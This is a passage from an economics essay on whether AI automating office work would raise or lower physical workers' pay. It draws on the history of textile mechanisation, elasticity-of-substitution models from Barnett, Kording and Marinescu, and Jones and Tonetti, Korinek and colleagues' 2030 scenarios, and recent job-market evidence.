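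Allen also uses Ireland as a natural experiment. By the 1840s, power looms had driven most cotton hand weavers in Britain out of business, and the same looms could weave linen with small changes. Linen makers in Ulster still used hand weavers because Irish wages were low. The famine of the 1840s killed many people and drove others to emigrate, wages rose in the 1850s, and power looms spread. The change was slower than this suggests because linen looms still needed technical adjustments. Planters in the flooded cotton counties along the Mississippi later also turned to machines after losing workers.

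Allen makes a similar, disputed argument about spinning. He thinks that hand spinners' wages had risen by the eighteenth century, which made even the crude first spinning machines worth building. Humphries and Schneider (2016), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected records of spinners' pay and output from the late sixteenth century to the early nineteenth, and found that spinning was widespread, badly paid and unproductive. In a further paper, they argue that spinners' wages did not change in a way that could explain the spinning jenny, the first of these machines. Allen (2020), in *Spinning their wheels*, replied that their data show little about the incentive to mechanise, and offered new evidence for his own estimates.

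If Humphries and Schneider are right, employers must have had other reasons to mechanise spinning. They suggest that one was control, since merchants could rarely check how fast or how well women spun at home. The dispute matters less for weaving, where several kinds of evidence indicate that pay was high during the boom. The power loom is therefore the main evidence for the claim that a bottleneck encourages invention.

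Plentiful cheap labour delayed power looms in Ulster, as farm history suggested it would. In England, though, most power looms went into use after hand weavers' pay had collapsed. By then the looms had become much faster, reaching about 100 passes a minute by 1836 and 200 by 1860, and no weaver could accept a wage low enough to compete. High wages may be needed only until the first poor machines can cover their costs. After that, improvements made while the machines are in use can lower costs faster than wages fall. An influx of displaced office workers into physical jobs might delay robots if it comes before that point, but probably not for long if it comes after.

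### Engels' pause

The weavers lost more than most workers, but the average British worker also gained little for decades. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

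Allen argues that the new technology increased the demand for capital. The return on capital rose from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Business owners saved much of this income and invested it in more machines and buildings. Until about 1830, equipment per worker grew slowly and so did wages. In his account, wages rose along with output once investment had caught up with what the technology required.

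In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts disputes Allen's numbers. He calculates that output per worker rose 39 percent by Allen's own method, and newer data give almost the same result. Real wages over the same sixty years rose 12 percent in one series, 18 percent in another that Allen built, 35 percent in a third and 46.5 percent in a series by Gregory Clark, which shows no pause. Neither Allen nor Crafts finds Clark's series convincing, so wages probably lagged, but by less than the famous figures suggest.

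Crafts estimates that labour's share of national income hardly fell, from 61 percent in 1770 to 60 percent in 1860, while the share of profits rose from 17 to 31 percent, mostly at the expense of landowners. Allen estimates that labour's share fell from 56 to 44 percent over roughly the same period. Estimates of wage growth depend on which prices economists use to adjust wages. An employer compares the wage with the price of what the worker makes, and a worker compares it with the price of bread and rent. Between 1770 and 1830, wages rose 24 percent measured by the prices of what Britain produced, about the same as output per worker, but only 14 percent measured by the cost of living, because British manufactures were becoming cheaper much faster than food.

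The cost of living matters more to a worker, so even on Crafts' figures most people waited a long time for small gains. But he warns against using the period as a template for AI, because productivity grew so slowly. Output per worker rose by about 0.3 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, and steam power contributed almost nothing to that. As late as 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13 percent of workers. People could do more than a third of American jobs from home, so AI could affect far more of the economy at once. Economy-wide averages from 1800 are therefore a poor guide to its effects. The experience of weavers, whose whole trade changed, is probably a better guide, and Crafts agrees that mechanisation was devastating for them.

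### Why one machine helped workers and the next did not

Spinning machines raised weavers' pay, but power looms did not raise anyone's pay to a similar degree. Acemoglu and Johnson see this as the main lesson of the period. Automation can raise wages if it makes a neighbouring industry need more workers, as mechanised spinning did for weaving. By the time weaving was mechanised, spinning already had been, and no other industry grew fast enough to employ the weavers.

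The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his main book explaining that he had changed his mind. In a letter that year he wrote that if machines could do all the work, nobody would need labour. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his view, though nobody has found the moment when it did.

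They give two reasons why wages later recovered. First, from the 1830s, and more widely after 1850, railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, such as repair, design and clerical jobs. Second, workers gained power. Before 1832 fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. Their explanation puts more weight on politics than Allen's, in which wages recovered because investment caught up. Both explanations could be true, and the wage figures alone can't show which mattered more.

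Factory owners also decided when and how fast people worked, which hand weavers had decided for themselves. Acemoglu and Johnson worry that AI could similarly be used to watch workers more closely. This concern applies directly to jobs in which AI directs human workers, which could absorb displaced office workers and still be worse than the jobs they lost.

### Muscle and attention

Textile machines still needed people to mind them. A power loom threw the shuttle by itself, but someone had to watch for broken threads, mend them and supply more yarn. In *More Machines or Better Machines?*, Bessen (2008) found that much of the labour saved in nineteenth-century weaving came from the knowledge and skill that weavers acquired, not from inventions. Each improvement in the loom let a weaver make more cloth with the same attention, which is why cheap cloth could create jobs.

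Kevin Drum objected to comparing AI with looms because AI replaces human attention. Anton Korinek made the same point in an interview in Knowable Magazine, *What happens to the weavers?*. Textile machines replaced dexterity as well as strength, since hand spinning depended more on dexterity. But they left the watching and judging to people, and a robot controlled by a capable AI might do those too.

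The textile history is less reassuring if robots can do physical work without supervision. Lower prices for building or cleaning would then increase sales without increasing employment. Bessen's effect could still apply while robots need supervisors. A wage recovery like the one after 1840 is also in doubt, because in Allen's account that recovery depended on new mills and equipment needing workers. Factories that need no workers could keep expanding without raising anyone's pay.

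Whether a bottleneck raises pay depends on how closely two kinds of work are tied together, not on whether a machine replaces muscle or attention. Yarn is useless until someone weaves it, so cheap yarn was bound to make weavers scarce. Much office work isn't tied to physical work in this way. Cheap tax advice doesn't create a need for bricklayers, though cheap architectural drawings might.

Allen's cost comparison also still applies, since it uses only a wage, the price of a machine and how much the machine can do. The problem the spinners faced still applies too. The jobs that replaced theirs were in other counties and went mostly to other people, and many families were still waiting for work two generations later.

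## What cheap thinking does to the value of physical work

How much cheap thinking would raise physical workers' pay, as cheap yarn raised weavers', depends on how easily an economy can replace one kind of work with the other. Matthew Barnett's formula for Epoch AI can put numbers on this. Without the term for the general level of technology, which doesn't change here, it is

Y = [αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

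As before, Y is total output, R is remote work, whether people or AI do it, and N is all other work. N stands for physical work below, although it also includes jobs such as teaching a class in person. The weight α is 0.34, σ is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ is σ rewritten to simplify the algebra. If R and N both start at 1, Y does too.

AI raises R. To work out the effect on physical pay, suppose that employers compete for workers, so that a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. The physical wage, as a multiple of its starting level, is then

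physical wage = (Y/N)^(1/σ)

### How much physical pay would rise

If σ is 0.5, physical work is a tight bottleneck, and output can't rise above about 1.52 times its old level. Ten times as much remote work raises it to 1.44 times, and a hundred times as much to 1.51. The physical wage rises toward the square of the 1.52 limit, about 2.3 times its old level. Nearly all income goes to physical workers, because remote work is so plentiful that a little more of it adds almost nothing to output.

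If the elasticity of substitution between remote and physical work (σ) is 10, firms and customers can replace most physical work with remote work. A hundredfold increase in remote work then multiplies output by about 31 but the physical wage by only 1.4. Physical workers' share of income falls from 66 percent to about 3 percent.

Barnett uses these two values of σ for his pessimistic and optimistic scenarios. The table adds some values in between. In each row, remote work has grown a hundredfold and the amount of physical work has not changed.

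| σ | Output | Physical wage | Physical workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | over 99% |
| 1 | 4.8 times | 4.8 times | 66% |
| 2 | 16 times | 4.1 times | 16% |
| 4 | 26 times | 2.3 times | 6% |
| 10 | 31 times | 1.4 times | 3% |

Pay for physical work rises most at the middle values of σ in the table. When σ is very low, physical workers receive almost all of the output, but output hardly grows. When σ is very high, output grows enormously, but firms can get most of what they want without physical workers.

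If σ is 0.5, then after the hundredfold increase in remote work, one more physical worker adds about 10,000 times as much to output as one more digital worker. More AI would add very little, so investors who want to produce more have to add people or robots.

With σ at 10, one more physical worker adds only 1.6 times as much output as one more digital worker. Investors would buy robots instead of computers only if a robot cost less than 1.6 times as much as a digital worker. An economy 31 times as large could afford many robots, so people might still buy them, but not because a shortage of physical work was limiting output.

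A σ of 10 also conflicts with the first two steps of the five-step argument. In the formula, the value of one more remote worker falls by only 11 percent, however much AI there is, because customers keep finding uses for more remote work. Cognitive work would be plentiful but not cheap, and a human accountant could in principle keep about nine tenths of their old salary. Anyone who expects office pay to collapse is assuming a much lower σ.

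### Why newcomers need not lower the wage

In Barnett's pessimistic case, half of the displaced remote workers move into physical work, which raises both the number of physical workers and the ceiling on output by about a quarter. The physical wage stays at 2.3 times its old level despite the added competition for jobs.

The reason is that once remote work is unlimited, output is N, the number of physical workers, divided by 0.66. A quarter more physical workers produce a quarter more output, so each newcomer adds as much as the workers who were already there. Newcomers usually lower wages by leaving everyone with less to work with, but the only other input in this formula is remote work, which is unlimited.

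Bricklayers also need scaffolding, vans and somewhere to build. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, treat physical output as the product of workers and equipment, with an elasticity of 0.6 between them. Suppose we add this to Barnett's formula and assume that equipment initially earns a third of the income from physical work. If half of the displaced workers arrive and nobody adds equipment, the physical wage rises 2.0 times instead of 2.3. If all of them arrive, it rises 1.8 times. Physical workers still gain, but once equipment is included, newcomers reduce that gain.

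When half of them arrive, equipment owners earn about 2.9 times as much per machine as before, so they have good reason to buy more. The wage should recover if factories can make more vans and scaffolding, but nobody can make more land. *GATE* (2025), a larger Epoch AI model of AI and the economy, allows for an input such as land or natural resources whose supply can't grow. A city short of building plots would still be short of them if it hired every laid-off accountant as a builder, and landowners would take part of the gain.

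The formula also treats all physical work as one job, so it can't show pay collapsing in one crowded trade, as it did for hand weavers, while average pay for physical work rises.

### Evidence that σ is high, and evidence that it is low

Barnett's main reason for thinking that σ is well above 1 is the pandemic, when about a third of American workers switched to working from home. Output fell by about 9 percent, from an annual rate of $20.9 trillion at the end of 2019 to $19.1 trillion in the second quarter of 2020, but it should have collapsed if remote and in-person work were strong complements. Part of the fall also came from people who stopped working altogether. When Barnett fitted the formula to US data from 2008 onward, he got a σ of 12.9, though he warned against trusting the exact figure.

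Remote work during the pandemic showed that many office tasks can be done outside an office, but not that extra accounting can make up for missing roofers. An accountant who works at the kitchen table is still doing accounts, and the tasks that moved home were the easiest to move. The US government also spent heavily to support the economy in 2020, which made the fall in output smaller.

Barnett adds two doubts of his own. Official statistics may have missed a loss of quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video. People may also be able to do much more than 34 percent of work remotely, in which case output could have held up without a high σ. He thinks the second possibility matters little, because AI could then take over more work and the effect on the economy would still be very large.

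Physical workers' pay could rise a lot if AI does all the work that can be done online. Suppose that of every 100 workers, 34 work remotely, 26 work in person on tasks that could move online, such as routine consultations, and 40 do work that can't, such as roofing. Moving a few tasks online would reduce output only a little, as in 2020, so an economist would measure a high elasticity of substitution (σ) between remote and in-person work. AI could then take over the work of the first 60 people. If the elasticity between their work and the other 40 people's work is 0.5, output can rise to at most 2.5 times its original level, and pay for the remaining work to about six times, unless more people or robots do that work.

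A high σ today therefore doesn't rule out a bottleneck later. Small changes use up the easy replacements first, but a hundredfold increase in remote work would exhaust them and reach the tasks that no online work can replace. The economist Ben Golub made a related criticism of GATE, which also uses a single constant for how well AI and people complement each other. He expects that relationship to change as AI improves, for example if AI systems that once did routine tasks for experienced staff began to supervise or replace those staff.

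Barnett also cites a review of 682 estimates, from 72 studies, of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers. Most were between 1 and 3, but the reviewers concluded that the true value was closer to 4, because studies with low estimates were more likely to be published. Education is only a rough guide to whether a job can be done remotely. Surgeons are highly skilled and have to be in the room, while call-centre staff may have little education and can work from anywhere. The estimate still matters, because the physical wage in the table rises about four times if σ is 2, roughly the figure Tabarrok cited when comparing people with horses, and 2.3 times if σ is 4.

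Barnett's pessimistic σ of 0.5 is a figure economists often assume for substitution between food and other goods, since a starving person can't make do with more furniture. He called it a lower bound, but in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 for the many tasks that make up production. They rely on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than those values, because the studies' estimates also include the effect of machines taking over new tasks.

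They also point out that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to about 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If firms could easily use computing in place of other things, its share should have grown. This is the most relevant evidence for a bottleneck, because computers have already made one kind of thinking, calculation, almost free. But computers could do only a small part of office work during most of that time, so we can't be sure that AI would follow the same pattern.

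Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. The evidence doesn't settle the disagreement, because none of these studies directly measured the elasticity between remote and physical work. Kording and Marinescu borrowed their figure of 0.6 from studies of workers and machines in American factories. Kording's *Intelligence saturation* calls this elasticity the key parameter that nobody is measuring.

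### Wages that rise and then fall

Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, a labour economist, based their model on the idea that extra intelligence eventually stops adding value. Kording gives the example of a baseball player with an infinitely clever brain, who would still miss some balls because arms can move only so fast.

The model has a physical sector that uses workers and equipment, and an intelligence sector that uses workers and AI. The elasticity of substitution between the two sectors' output is 0.6. About 30 percent of workers start in the physical sector, based on the share of Americans whose jobs require using their feet or legs. Workers are identical and can change sectors freely, so both sectors pay the same wage. The main simulation keeps the amounts of equipment and AI fixed and raises the share of cognitive tasks done by AI from zero to 100 percent.

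At first wages rise, because better and cheaper cognitive work makes everyone more productive. Later they fall, because more and more people crowd into the physical sector and share the same equipment. With Kording and Marinescu's starting values, each further step of automation changes wages by this amount:

percentage change in wage = 1.67 × (percentage rise in output before anyone moves − percentage rise in the share of workers in physical jobs)

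For example, if further automation raises output by 3 percent and the share of workers in physical jobs by 2 percent, wages rise by about 1.7 percent. If that share rises by 5 percent instead, wages fall by about 3.3 percent. In the model, automation can lower wages only if it pushes people into physical jobs, so the share of workers in those jobs should rise before or while wages fall, which makes it a useful early warning.

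Marinescu estimates that wage growth will slow once AI does about a third of cognitive tasks, according to *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*, a notice from Penn SP2, her school at the University of Pennsylvania. Computers took over some office work long before language models. Kording and Marinescu use the decline of routine office jobs to estimate that automation had covered about 14 percent of the way by 2018. If they are right, the peak could come early in the spread of AI.

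However, the peak depends on the weights that Kording and Marinescu gave to the physical sector in the economy and to equipment within that sector. They chose these values to illustrate a rise and fall in wages. When they raised the physical sector's weight from 0.20 to 0.35, wages rose throughout. Doubling the amount of equipment gave a steeper rise and a higher peak, which is why they recommend subsidising investment in areas such as construction.

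The decline also depends on the amount of AI staying fixed. In another set of simulations, AI takes over all cognitive tasks within five years while the amount of AI keeps growing. If it doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. If it doubles every two years, they rise more slowly. Wages fall in these simulations only if AI grows slowly and the two sectors are substitutes, with an elasticity of 1.33, but they recover after AI has taken over every cognitive task. Computing power for AI has been growing quickly, so the faster scenarios seem more realistic than the one with fixed AI, and the model is better evidence that physical pay could fall than that it will.

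Kording and Marinescu also assume that robots can't profitably replace people in the physical sector, because robot prices fall much more slowly than AI prices. A reader of Kording's essay objected that if robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware, better AI would improve them almost as fast as it improves office software. Binder similarly thinks that adequate machines have existed for decades. If they are right, the period of high wages for physical work could be very short or never come.

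### Physical work that machines can't do

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy in which computers can eventually do all valuable work. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same job, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero as computing power grows. This would limit wages for physical work, because an electrician couldn't earn more than it costs to have a machine do the wiring. Farm wages seem to have reached a similar limit in the 1960s, when growers replaced the braceros with machines.

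*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes one assumption. Physical tasks cost far more to automate than cognitive ones, and machines may never be able to do some essential physical tasks at all. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, output is

Y = A × C^(1−β) × P^β

where C is the amount of cognitive work, P is the amount of physical work, β is the weight of physical work, and A is the level of technology. This is the formula for a σ of exactly 1. If at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate, labour's share of income settles at β and stays there. If every task has a finite cost, however high, and computing power keeps growing, the share eventually falls to zero, as it does in the paper's worked example.

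The need for physical work never stops growth in this model, because more cognitive work always raises output when σ is 1. In the worked example, β is 0.5 and computing power grows by about 20 percent a year. Once AI does all the cognitive work, output grows by about 10 percent a year even if the workforce doesn't grow. Workers receive half of output, so their wages also grow by about 10 percent a year. Over the eighty years before machines can do the physical task, wages would rise to about 3,000 times their starting level.

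Employers would hardly pay such wages for eighty years without looking for a cheaper machine. The model ignores this because it fixes in advance how much computing power the physical task needs, so only growth in computing power brings automation closer. Allen's history of the power loom suggests that high wages can also bring it closer, since the high pay of hand weavers made it worth developing a loom that was barely good enough to compete. If wages rose even a few times over, investors would probably put far more money into robots, and the eighty-year wait would shorten.

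### Weak links and the workers who move

Jones and Tonetti divide production into many tasks, each of which a person or a machine does, whichever is cheaper. Every task is essential, so the ones that improve least hold back the rest, and they call these tasks weak links. Suppose machines become infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

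where s is the share of national income that people now pay for those tasks. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would add only about 2 percent to output. For all cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti assume that s is one third, which is half of what workers now earn. Output then rises by 18 percent if σ is 0.3 and by 50 percent if it is 0.5. Barnett's formula has the same ceiling, so he and they disagree about σ and not about how bottlenecks work.

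With σ at 0.3, output grows by less than a fifth, but the people and machines that do the remaining two thirds of the work earn about 1.8 times as much as before, because they now receive nearly all the income. This increase is smaller than in Barnett's pessimistic case, but it is still a considerable reason to build robots.

Jones and Tonetti's historical research supports the same conclusion. They estimate that American businesses would have had 87 percent less productivity growth after 1950 if they had kept using machines only for the tasks machines already did that year. Using machines for more tasks contributed much more than improving them at tasks they already did. If AI follows this pattern, the largest gains would come from extending it to physical work.

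The figure of 87 percent depends on how quickly machines took over tasks, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT to judge long lists of tasks decade by decade. In their main estimates, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. When they halved the speed of automation, the gap fell to 0.1 points. The conclusion therefore depends on how accurately ChatGPT judged what a factory or farm had automated in 1957.

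Their forecasts vary even more. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only about 2.5 percent a year by 2075, but it accelerates much sooner if all machines improve as fast as computers have.

Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which machines can never do 5 percent of tasks. With σ at 0.3, infinitely productive machines on the other 95 percent would multiply output by about 3.6. Binder estimated that production could grow twentyfold if people still had to do one task in 20. The estimates differ mainly because Binder assumes everyone moves to the remaining tasks, while Jones and Tonetti hold the number of people doing them fixed. If all the displaced workers moved to those tasks, twenty times as many people would do them, and output would be multiplied by about 72. Pay for that work would be the same either way, so displaced workers who didn't move to it would lose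 the most.

Jones and Tonetti's model, like Kording and Marinescu's, lets workers change tasks freely. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that changing jobs is costly in practice. They add that wages can fall significantly in the short to medium run, while laid-off workers look for new jobs, even if automation eventually raises average wages. GATE simulates two extremes, one in which every displaced worker moves smoothly to tasks that AI hasn't taken over and one in which they all leave the workforce for good.

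## Whether displaced office workers move into physical jobs

Economists who model a shortage of physical work usually leave out how office workers move into physical jobs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models that move month by month, up to the start of 2030. The AI company Anthropic published the paper through its research institute in September. Its three scenarios are illustrations, with no probabilities attached.

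### A model of changing fields

The model divides American workers into two groups. The cognitive group is everyone in management, professional, sales and office occupations, which employed 62.4 percent of workers in 2025. The second group is everyone else, and in the model AI does none of their tasks.

This split doesn't quite match the one between cognitive and physical work. The other group is mostly builders, drivers, cleaners, cooks and care assistants, but it also includes detectives and site supervisors, whose work is largely handling information and making decisions. The cognitive group includes nurses, surgeons, schoolteachers and shop assistants, who have to work in person. A paralegal who retrains as a nurse therefore doesn't count as having moved.

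How much work AI takes over depends on the share of tasks it can do and how often people use it for them. In the extreme scenario, AI can do half of the tasks people did in 2024 and people use it for those tasks 60 percent of the time, so it does 30 percent of all tasks, or nearly half of cognitive work. In this scenario, AI replaces the worker instead of helping in nine cases out of ten, and no new tasks appear for people to do.

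AI also makes the country richer, which increases demand for the other group's work. For small changes, the number of workers that employers in that group want follows this rule:

percentage growth in other jobs = percentage growth in output per worker − 0.5 × percentage growth in the wage

The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so when higher wages make builders and cleaners more expensive, customers cut back by only half as much, in percentage terms, as wages rise. If people could move freely between occupation groups, the extreme scenario would end with about 23 percent fewer workers in cognitive occupations and about 39 percent more in the others.

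Changing groups does have a cost. Laid-off workers look for jobs in both groups, but a search outside their own field is less effective. Korinek and colleagues represent this with a search discount, μ:

effective search for other jobs = unemployed people from other jobs + μ × unemployed people from cognitive jobs

In normal times μ is 0.17, so a hundred laid-off cognitive workers compete for jobs in the other group about as effectively as 17 people who used to work there. In the US government's monthly household survey for 2010 to 2019, among unemployed people who found a job, 19 percent of cognitive workers found it in the other group, and 11 percent of workers from the other group found a cognitive job. The odds of crossing were therefore 19 to 81 and 11 to 89. Multiplying these odds cancels out the effect of one group hiring faster than the other, and the square root of the product is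 0.17.

In the extreme scenario μ is 0.04, so the same hundred people count as four. This figure is an assumption, because AI hasn't yet displaced enough workers to measure it. Korinek and colleagues give two reasons for expecting a lower figure than in the past. Among people who lose a job and find another, 28 percent of sales and office staff leave cognitive work, but only 10 percent of managers and professionals do, which implies a μ of about 0.09 for the latter group. Changing fields is also probably harder when many people try at once and employers haven't yet created the jobs they would move into.

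Cognitive wages are also slow to fall. At any moment there is some lower wage at which firms would keep all their cognitive workers, and the gap between that wage and the one they pay shrinks by half each year. Until it closes, firms lay people off. The results for the start of 2030 are as follows, with GDP and wages compared with an economy without AI:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
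| Share of tasks AI does | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Search discount (μ) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

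In the extreme scenario, cognitive jobs equal to about 13 percent of the labour force disappear in three and a half years. Unemployment rises by about 8 percentage points, so only about five in 13 displaced workers have found work in other occupations by 2030, compared with about two thirds in the substantial scenario. By then, offices in the extreme scenario have cut nearly all the jobs they would eventually cut, but other occupations have taken on little more than a third of the extra workers they would employ if nothing hindered workers from moving.

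### Why slow movement raises physical pay

Most of the wage increase in other occupations comes from this delay. If workers could move freely, both groups would earn the same wage, which in the substantial scenario would be 1.9 percent higher than without AI. Because they can't, wages in the other occupations are 5.9 percent higher. In the extreme scenario, the same equations give an increase of about 7 percent with free movement and 33.6 percent without it.

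In Barnett's formula, newcomers to physical jobs don't change the physical wage because remote work is unlimited. Here, AI does only about half of cognitive work and people must do the rest, so the physical and cognitive wages would converge if workers could move freely between the two kinds of work.

These results support the concern that if the fourth step goes smoothly, it would delay the fifth, because robots save less money when physical workers earn less. Korinek and colleagues can't show whether employers would respond to the higher wages by buying robots, because they leave out advances in robotics. That omission is the main reason they stop at 2030.

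How much cognitive workers lose through lower pay rather than unemployment depends on how fast their wages fall, and economists don't agree on that speed. In the extreme scenario, if wages take about seven years to close half the gap, cognitive wages end up 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages adjust at once, only 2.6 percent are unemployed, but cognitive wages are 42 percent lower and other wages 70 percent higher. All workers in the model start with the same pay, so a builder would then earn about three times as much as an office worker.

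Even so, cognitive employment would fall by only 1.3 percent by 2030 in that case. Such a small fall is hard to believe, and it results from the model letting people change groups only after they become unemployed. Real office workers can apply for other jobs while they still have one, and many would if builders earned three times as much.

The model also leaves out young people's choice of career. It assigns new workers to the two groups in proportion to each group's current size, even if office pay has collapsed. Victorian bootmaking, by contrast, shrank because young men stopped entering the craft. If the model included these two routes, more people would end up in physical work and pay for that work would rise less, though young people's choices would have a smaller effect over a few years than over a generation.

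The model is also too optimistic because it leaves out the fall in spending when people lose their jobs. With unemployment near 12 percent, customers might put off new roofs and restaurant meals while office workers were applying for jobs in roofing and restaurants. The results also depend on how quickly investors add buildings, computers and equipment. If they respond a third as strongly as Korinek and colleagues assume, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent lower than without AI instead of 9.7 percent higher.

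### What the job figures show so far

In the model's starting estimate for mid-2026, AI does about 1.4 percent of the economy's tasks. That is probably low, since the estimate relies partly on data from late 2025 and counts tasks on which people rarely use AI as zero. Nearly all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so we can't tell from today's job figures which one we are in, though we can use them to check whether the second step, the loss of office jobs, has begun.

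American white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, or roughly 2 percent, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. These figures come from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US, as described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The report's best-known figure, a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, is an estimate of how many more there would be if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The actual number is about 32 million.

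Neither figure shows how much of the change AI caused. The researchers think AI may be partly to blame, but they also point to higher interest rates and to companies undoing their heavy hiring during the pandemic. Employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services began to fall in late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026). Very few firms could have replaced staff with ChatGPT so soon after its release that November, so something else must have started the decline, even if AI has since prolonged it.

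The 4.4 million new jobs elsewhere don't show that office workers moved into them either. That number is a net count of jobs, and it would be the same if immigrants, school-leavers or people returning to work had filled every one.

The best evidence that AI has reduced hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The comparison removes shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a rise in its borrowing costs. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does the task itself, and it remained when the paper excluded technology companies, where pandemic overhiring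 is an obvious alternative explanation.

Firms might have cut junior staff in those occupations for reasons other than AI, but interest rates alone probably wouldn't produce this pattern by age and type of task. Firms also adjusted the number of jobs and hardly changed pay, which fits the scenarios' assumption that office wages are slow to fall.

Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that finds AI is not the main or only cause of unemployment among graduates. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites a survey of 1,250 American workers this summer, in which about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9 percent said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement. Three percent of that sample is fewer than 40 people, and workers don't always know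 why an employer let them go.

Employers' accounts are similar. In last year's survey on AI by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. In this year's survey, 14 percent said it had, while two thirds saw little or no change (Rike and Buchanan 2026, *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*).

These findings are compatible if firms are mainly hiring fewer people instead of dismissing current staff. The Burning Glass researchers think so, and wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". Surveys that ask people whether they lost a job to AI would not count these people. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries that use AI heavily, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

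The first people AI pushes toward physical work may be 23-year-olds with no office career to give up, rather than the displaced office workers people usually describe. People that young can change direction far more easily than a 45-year-old accountant.

### Who could make the move

Some young workers are already leaving office jobs for teaching, health care and the trades (Yoder, 2026, *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*). Trade school enrolment has also risen as students worry about AI and the security of white-collar work (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026, *Trade schools see enrollment bumps as students worry about AI, job security*). Both accounts link these moves to fear of AI, which can change people's plans before AI takes any jobs. Students who enrol in a trade school may not finish, and many would have chosen a trade anyway.

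In slides from March, Levanon (2026), an economist at the Burning Glass Institute, reported a shortage of blue-collar workers and high unemployment among young graduates. He also noted that the American working-age population had stopped growing and that immigration policy was having a major effect on the labour market. These changes could make builders and care workers scarce even if AI had never done any office work, so a rise in their pay over the next few years wouldn't by itself confirm the third step.

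Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in McKinsey's *Workforce in motion*, made the largest attempt to measure how hard it is for people with established careers to change occupation. They estimate that about 11 million Americans, or 7 percent of employees, may need to do so over the next decade, with a range of six million to 16 million depending on how fast employers automate. For each declining occupation, they looked for growing ones and assessed how many of the required skills workers already had, whether pay would hold up, and how long any legally required qualification would take.

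By this measure, only about one in seven can move with little or no retraining, roughly 1.6 million of the 11 million. Almost half face large skill gaps, lower pay or a need for additional qualifications. These figures come from a model under one set of assumptions, as Ramírez and colleagues say, and nobody has yet observed the moves.

Qualifications may be the hardest barrier to overcome, since about 85 percent of the growing jobs require one. Forethought expects AI to guide untrained people through physical tasks, which would shorten the time it takes to learn a job, but electricians would still need a licence. Where the law doesn't require a qualification, employers who are short of staff could stop asking for it, so part of the barrier should weaken as the shortage grows.

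In McKinsey's estimates, much of the job growth is in health care and construction, but some is in management. The declining jobs are mostly in offices and shops, but some are in transport and logistics. Some displaced office workers would therefore compete with displaced warehouse staff for the same openings.

### What happened to displaced workers in the past

In the early twentieth century, operating a telephone switchboard was among the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the country's telephone network, and most of those jobs disappeared. Cities got the switches at different times, so in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross could compare cities that had them with cities that didn't.

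Young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as before. Fewer worked as operators, but more worked as typists, secretaries and waitresses. But ten years after the switch, women who had already been operators were more likely than operators in other cities to be in a lower-paid occupation or not working.

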